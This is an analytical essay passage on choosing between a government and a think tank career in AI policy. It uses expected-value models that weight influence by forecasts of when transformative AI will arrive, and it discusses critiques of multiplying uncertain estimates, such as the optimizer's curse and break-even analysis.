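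Specialising quickly also has a drawback. Like the essay, a guide by 80,000 Hours tells readers to prepare for unpredictable policy windows, but it warns early-career people against specialising narrowly in AI if that means giving up contacts and practical knowledge of how policy works. An expert on one kind of chip export rule may know more about it than anyone in Congress but not know whom to call when a bill is about to change.

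Expertise does not by itself bring rank. Even fast promotion from GS-9 to GS-13 normally takes three years. A newcomer with a year's experience will usually have to persuade officials rather than make decisions, and that may be easier from a think tank than from a junior government post.

A rough calculation shows what success rate would make the fast route worthwhile. Suppose that a newcomer at a think tank who becomes a leading expert has a middle-ranking official's influence, 3 units, in year 2, while one who doesn't has 0.5 units. The Commerce job brings 0.94 units that year. The break-even chance of success is therefore:

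(0.94 − 0.5) ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 18%

The think tank would be far better in that year with a 50% success rate and clearly worse with a 2% rate. The essay's examples are compatible with both rates.

Being an expert also has less counterfactual impact than it seems, because if a motivated person can master a niche in 12 months, so can whoever would otherwise have worked on it. Expertise adds the most in the first months after an issue appears, before others have caught up, and in niches that other capable people have ignored.

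## Which inputs change the verdict

The worked example valued a 40-year career at 879 years of entry-level influence, with a median of 20 years until transformative AI. It assumed that promotion is certain every four years, each promotion triples influence, and nobody loses the top job. The table below changes one assumption at a time and recalculates V for three medians, each with a constant hazard rate.

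| Change to the example | Median of 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 879 | 396 | 57 |
| Half of people are promoted at each step | 194 | 94 | 19 |
| One person in four is promoted at each step | 72 | 38 | 11 |
| Promotions come every eight years | 333 | 125 | 14 |
| The top rank lasts four years, then the person drops one rank | 482 | 245 | 47 |
| The career ends after year 20 | 284 | 170 | 41 |

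In the second and third rows, people have a chance of promotion at the end of years 4, 8, 12 and 16. Those who miss a promotion keep their rank, and nobody moves up after year 16. With a one-in-four chance, average influence grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1), so it levels off at about 5 units instead of 81. Continuing the promotions until year 36 would raise V from 72 to 135 with a median of 20 years, but only from 11 to 12 with a median of four.

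V is the same as in the second row if promotion is certain but only doubles a person's influence. This is because V depends only on average influence, which doubles at each step in both cases.

The median AI arrival time and the chance of promotion matter most. Moving the median from 20 years to four divides V by 15, and cutting the chance of promotion from certain to one in four divides it by 12. Losing the top job matters less. It reduces V by almost half when the median is 20 years, but by less than a fifth when it is four, because AI will then probably arrive before anyone reaches the top job.

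Changing one input at a time hides how much each input's effect depends on the others. If the chance of promotion is one in four, the same change in the median divides V by 7 instead of 15.

A realistic chance of promotion probably lies between those in the second and third rows. If the top rank represents the senior posts that about 2–5% of entrants reach, the chance of promotion at each of the four steps must be roughly 38–47%. But the example gives that rank a value of 81, which is near the high end of the plausible range for senior posts.

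### Break-even against constant influence

A V of 72 could be excellent or poor, depending on the alternative. The simplest alternative is a job that brings the same influence every year for 40 years. Its break-even value is V divided by the sum of the survival probabilities. With a median of 20 years, the sum is 22.0, so the break-even value is 879 ÷ 22.0, or about 40 units a year. With a median of four years, the sum is 6.3 and the break-even value is about 9.

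| Change to the example | Median of 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 28 | 9 |
| Half of people are promoted at each step | 8.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| One person in four is promoted at each step | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Promotions come every eight years | 15 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| The top rank lasts four years, then the person drops one rank | 22 | 18 | 7.4 |

For all three medians, the government career has a higher expected value than a steady job worth 5 units a year if promotion is certain, and a lower one if one person in four is promoted. The choice of median changes the verdict only when the steady job's annual value falls inside a row's range, such as 1.7 to 3.3 units when one person in four is promoted.

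By the same calculation, a government career breaks even with a steady 3 units a year when the chance of promotion at each step is 23%, if the median time until AI is 20 years. The break-even chance rises to 28% with a median of ten years and 50% with a median of four.

The graduate's prospects change less over time than any of these. The next table shows the constant level of influence that would match her government career, based on her estimated chances of holding a junior, middle or senior rank over her first 20 years.

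| Values of junior, middle and senior ranks | Constant hazard, median of 4 years | Her own distribution, median of 10 | Constant hazard, median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 3, 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

For her, the timeline hardly matters unless the rank values are very high. Her expected influence changes little after year 5, so an early arrival reduces the value of the government career and the steady job by nearly the same proportion. The rank values matter far more. A think tank job worth 2 units a year would beat government in the first two rows and lose badly in the third, whichever median she used.

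The chance of doing harm is the only input that can make V negative. If an official's chance of pushing policy in the wrong direction is above the break-even level, a later arrival of advanced AI or a faster promotion makes the expected result worse.

### How a small late tail comes to dominate

V is linear in the timeline distribution, so if someone gives 90% weight to one forecast and 10% to another, the combined V is 90% of the first forecast's V plus 10% of the second's. The median of the combined forecast can't be calculated by averaging the two medians in this way.

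Take a person with a median of four years who then gives 10% weight to the forecast with a median of 20. Her overall median moves to only about 4.5 years, but her V with certain promotion becomes:

0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 879 = 139

That is 2.4 times her original figure, and 63% of it comes from the 10% weight. The break-even value doubles from 9 to 18. Two people who would both say "AI in about four years" could therefore disagree by more than a factor of two about what a government career is worth.

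The early tail has a much smaller effect. If she instead gave 10% weight to AI arriving almost immediately, V would fall by at most 10%, because a career that does no harm is worth at least zero in that case.

Late years dominate for as long as a person's expected rank value grows faster than the survival probability falls. With a median of four years, survival halves every four years, so expected influence has to more than double over the same period. If a promotion triples influence and p is the chance of getting it, expected influence grows by a factor of 1 + 2p at each step:

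(1 + 2p) × 0.5 > 1, so p > 50%

The threshold is 16% if the median time until AI arrives is ten years, and 7% if it is 20 years. Even with a median of four years, which gives only an 18% chance that AI has not arrived by year 10, 79% of V comes from the years after year 10 if promotion is certain. If the chance of promotion is one in four, 38% of V comes from those years.

Slow promotion therefore reduces the late tail's contribution to V but doesn't eliminate it. With one-in-four promotion, adding the 10% weight still raises V by a factor of 1.6, and the tail accounts for 43% of the total. The break-even value rises only from 1.7 to 2.1.

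The weight on the tail is also hard to estimate, and few forecasters would claim to know whether it should be 5% or 10%. Lowering it from 10% to 5% cuts V by 30% when promotion is certain, but moves the median only from 4.5 to 4.2 years.

### What leverage does to the tail

Levin's leverage weights reduce the contribution of later years. For a career that starts in January 2027, the first two years count triple and each year after the tenth counts as a third of a year.

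| Promotion certain | Without leverage | With leverage |
|---|---|---|
| V, median of 20 years | 879 | 315 |
| V, median of 4 years | 57 | 31 |
| V, 90% on the 4-year forecast and 10% on the 20-year one | 139 | 59 |
| Share of that mixture from the 20-year forecast | 63% | 53% |

The tail's share falls less than one might expect because the weights also cut the late years of the four-year forecast, where most of that forecast's value lies. Reducing the late weight from 1/3 to 1/10 would lower the share to 39%. Applying the weights to the date AI arrives, instead of the year the work is done, gives a share of 58%.

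Leverage has a larger effect on the comparison with a steady job, because a steady job brings much more of its influence early. With certain promotion, the break-even values fall from 40 to 19 and from 9 to 3.3. With one-in-four promotion, they fall from 3.3 to 2.1 and from 1.7 to about 1.3. At one-in-four odds and on a 20-year median, a steady job worth 2.5 units would beat the slow government career only with leverage.

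Levin thinks the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as those for milder ones. Someone whose choice depends on the exact weights should treat the options as very close in value.

### When the inputs depend on each other

The formula for V assumes that its inputs are independent. They probably are not, and the resulting errors overstate V in some cases and understate it in others.

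#### Urgency

A government that sees transformative AI coming may promote the people who understand it. Suppose promotions come every two years instead of every four if the four-year forecast is right. If promotion is certain, V on that forecast rises from 57 to 158, and the break-even value rises from 9 to 25. In the mixture with 10% weight on the later forecast, the late tail's share drops from 63% to 38%. Faster promotion on short timelines therefore makes government look better on those timelines and makes the decision less sensitive to the tail.

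An alarmed government could also fill senior posts with people from AI companies, which would lower the chance of promotion when it mattered most.

#### Who controls AI

Taylor and MacAskill expect government control of AI projects to be more likely if AI arrives later. If they are right, rank values may also rise with later arrival. Suppose that the four-year and 20-year forecasts are equally likely, and that every government post is worth half its usual value under the first and one and a half times its usual value under the second. The average rank value is unchanged, so a model that treats arrival time and rank values as independent gives a V of 468. The correct figure is 673, because posts are worth more when careers are longer.

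Other changes could reduce the value of long careers. Ord warns that if many years pass without transformative effects, people who worry about catastrophic AI risk may lose influence because others may see their ideas as discredited. That would lower the rank value of someone known for those ideas in the late years that supply most of V.

#### Elections

An election can close off political appointments for a whole presidential term, so the years when an appointment is likely are clustered. If a model has the right average chance of an appointment in each year, this clustering makes the possible results more spread out but doesn't change V. The first term isn't an average one, though, because we already know who holds the White House.

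Someone who wants a political appointment and belongs to the party out of power in January 2027 has almost no chance of getting one until January 2029. With a median AI timeline of four years, those two years contain 29% of her survival-weighted working time over 40 years, compared with 9% for a median of 20 years. A model that gave her an average chance in every year would therefore overstate the value of the appointment route, and by more on short timelines. The same model would understate the route's value for a member of the president's party.

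Levin groups years into four-year periods partly because they roughly match presidential administrations, which he considers a natural calendar for policy careers. The party in power can also affect how valuable a post is. Delaney's list of reasons to focus on longer timelines includes the view that the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules. If that view is right, career staff would also have lower rank values until 2029.

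Ord points out that if AI arrives in 2035, the relevant administration is two elections away and nobody knows who will run it. He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. The next administration may not want an official who earned promotion by becoming closely identified with its predecessor.

#### The option to switch

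Real people leave jobs that are going badly, and this makes a job with uncertain prospects worth more than the formula suggests.

Take the one-in-four version with a median of 20 years, and suppose that a steady job worth 3 units a year stays open. The government career is worth 72 if the person never leaves. If she moves to the steady job when she misses her first promotion at the end of year 4, the plan is worth:

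3.8 + 0.25 × 136 + 0.75 × 55 = 79

The first term is the value of her four entry-level years, the second is the value of her later career if she is promoted, and the third is the value of the steady job from year 5. All three already include the chance that AI arrives first.

With the option to switch, the steady job would have to bring 4.5 units a year instead of 3.3 to match starting in government. If the median time until AI arrives is four years, the break-even value stays at about 1.7, because half the time AI will arrive before she learns whether she has been promoted. The option therefore favors government mainly for people who expect AI to take a long time.

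The gain depends on the steady job still being available later. If a think tank would hire her now but not after four years in a routine federal post, the option to switch is worth nothing. Someone at a think tank can also apply for a government post later, so a fair comparison includes the option to switch from either path.

Evidence about AI itself arrives more slowly. The person who starts with 10% weight on the 20-year forecast should raise it to 16% after four years without transformative AI and to 31% after ten. By then, a slow career would look more attractive, but she would have to start it near the bottom unless her other work had qualified her for a higher rank.

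### The case against multiplying guesses

All of these figures come from multiplying uncertain numbers, and people who use such estimates professionally have given several reasons to distrust the results.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worse than estimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. This is because the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upward. In the paper's example, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

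Errors in a career model are more likely to multiply an estimate than to add a fixed amount to it. Suppose the graduate compares three equally good careers, and a typical error is a factor of three in either direction. The best-looking career will typically seem 2.5 times as good as it is. If she compares ten such careers, the best-looking one will typically seem more than five times as good as it is. When someone searches through many unusual career plans for the one with the highest V, a large part of that plan's lead is therefore likely to be error.

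The curse is smaller when the options really differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and to 0.21 when the gap is two. The chance of choosing the best option rises from one in three to 73% and then 92%. For the graduate, this means she would pick the best career about three times out of four if each were really three times as good as the next, and about nine times out of ten if each were nine times as good.

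The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse inflates the estimated value of a choice but doesn't make the choice a bad one. He considers decision trees in which a person first learns which situation she is in and then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging the expected payoffs of the options she picks overstates the value of the whole tree. The option to switch jobs has this structure. The 79 units in the example depend on the graduate knowing after four years which job is better for her, so a person who has to guess should expect less.

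Picking the career with the highest estimated value can go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others, because a rough estimate is more likely to be far too high. The estimate for a government career depends on promotions decades away, while the estimate for the think tank depends mostly on the next few years. A large lead for government is therefore weaker evidence than an equally large lead for the think tank.

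#### Taking estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that a rough estimate has to be combined with a prior, which is what a person would have believed without the estimate. In his example, most people would sensibly prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars to one with three reviews that average five.

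Dario Amodei worked out the formula for GiveWell. If the prior and the estimate's errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted value = (prior ÷ σ₀² + estimate ÷ σ₁²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₀² + 1 ÷ σ₁²)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the prior and of the estimate's error, respectively. For quantities that vary by multiples, the same formula applies to their logarithms.

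Suppose that before any calculation the graduate thought a government career was about as good as a steady job worth 3 units a year, give or take a factor of three. The model then gives 40, but she thinks it could easily be off by a factor of ten, so her adjusted central estimate is only about 5. If the model had given 9, she would adjust it to 3.7. The large gap between a 20-year median and a four-year one mostly disappears because she trusts her prior more than either result. If she thought the model was as reliable as her prior, the 40 would become 11.

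Karnofsky opposes multiplying a doubtful estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with an error as large as X adjusts to X ÷ (X² + 1). An estimate of 10 therefore adjusts to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01.

The prior is itself a judgement, and David Barry showed in the comments on the post how much priors can differ. He took a published estimate that a type of charity could save a life for $100 and assumed that this type was among the most cost-effective 5%. The prior expectation was then $4,500 per life saved if charities varied enormously in effectiveness, and $260 if they varied much less. For someone considering a government career, the nearest thing to a prior is the record of previous entrants, most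 of whom had other aims and did not expect an AI deadline.

Toby Ord replied that he agreed with adjusting estimates and had done so informally himself. He thought Karnofsky had mixed up two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. He also argued that a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, is sometimes the wrong prior. This matters for policy careers if a few officials have far more influence than the rest, because the adjustment is smaller under a prior that allows for such extremes. Karnofsky's practical objection still applies, since a person has to work out the right prior, and he doubts that a formula usually does this better than informed intuition.

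#### Errors that multiply

V is a product of several guesses, so their errors compound. Suppose five inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of two. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of nearly five if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 32 if they are all in the same direction. Optimism about one's own career could easily inflate the estimates of promotion chances, rank values and counterfactual impact together.

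A missing factor can distort the estimate even more. Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) uses the example of economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson's argument needs ten claims to hold, and he gives each a probability of 50–80%. Their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 11%, but if one of the probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the whole calculation is useless. Karnofsky thinks that omitted conditions and overestimated probabilities more often make unusual plans look too good than too bad.

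A career model might omit the condition that the graduate stays healthy and motivated for 40 years, or that her agency still works on AI in 2040. A 3% yearly chance of losing interest would by itself leave only about 30% of people committed after 40 years.

Karnofsky recommends looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of any uncertain one, however large its numbers. For the graduate, the perspectives would be V, 80,000 Hours' general advice against starting in a low-level civil service job, and the opinions of people who have worked in both offices. If V were ten times as high for government as for the think tank, that would count in favour of government, but it would not be ten times as much reason to go there.

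He also defends explicit models for some purposes. They make assumptions visible, so other people can criticise them, and they can reveal surprising conclusions that a general impression would hide. One example is the effect of a small probability of late timelines, which would be hard to notice without doing the multiplication.

### How well break-even values hold up

Using break-even values avoids part of this criticism because a user doesn't need a precise V and only has to judge whether an input is above or below a threshold.

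Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends this method for cases where officials can't put a number on a benefit. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost at least $546 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265–396 million in its main estimates. The department couldn't price the other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, but it could still ask whether those benefits were worth the difference, which on most reasonable assumptions was at least $200 million.

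The method works best when someone can put an upper or lower bound on the unknown quantity. If the graduate is confident that the think tank would bring her at least 4 units a year and that her chance of promotion at each step is at most one in four, the think tank has the higher expected value under all three medians in that version of the example, whether V is 11 or 72. When no bounds are available, Sunstein suggests comparing the quantity with similar ones that already have a value, or stating the conditions under which the choice would be justified.

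Errors that change the value of both options by the same proportion also cancel out of the break-even value. If the graduate overestimates by 50% how much every job in AI policy achieves, V is 50% too high but the comparison is unchanged. Errors in the timeline partly cancel. With one-in-four odds of promotion, shortening the median timeline from 20 years to four divides V by seven but the break-even value by only two. Errors that affect only one option don't cancel, so overestimating the chance of reaching the top still biases the comparison towards government.

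Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that the method helps much in hard cases. People resort to it when they can't make a reliable best guess, and he sees no reason to assume that they can reliably guess upper and lower bounds instead. The method's simplicity may also make them too confident in highly subjective bounds. He notes that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, treats such thresholds as only one aid to a decision.

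Farber's most important warning for career models is that it can be a mistake to ask only whether the break-even point will probably be reached. The most likely result may fall short of it while an unlikely one exceeds it by a wide margin.

A small chance of late timelines can change the verdict. Suppose the alternative to the fast government career is a steady job worth 12 units a year, and the graduate gives 90% weight to a forecast with a median of four years and 10% to one with a median of 20 years. The steady job wins on the first forecast, 75 units to 57, and government wins on the second, 879 to 264. Averaged over both, government wins by 139 to 94, although she is 90% sure of the forecast on which it loses. She should therefore use both forecasts to calculate the steady job's break-even value, then check whether the verdict holds with less weight on the later forecast. The break-even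 value is about 18 units a year at a weight of 10% and about 14 at 5%. Below 3%, the steady job wins.
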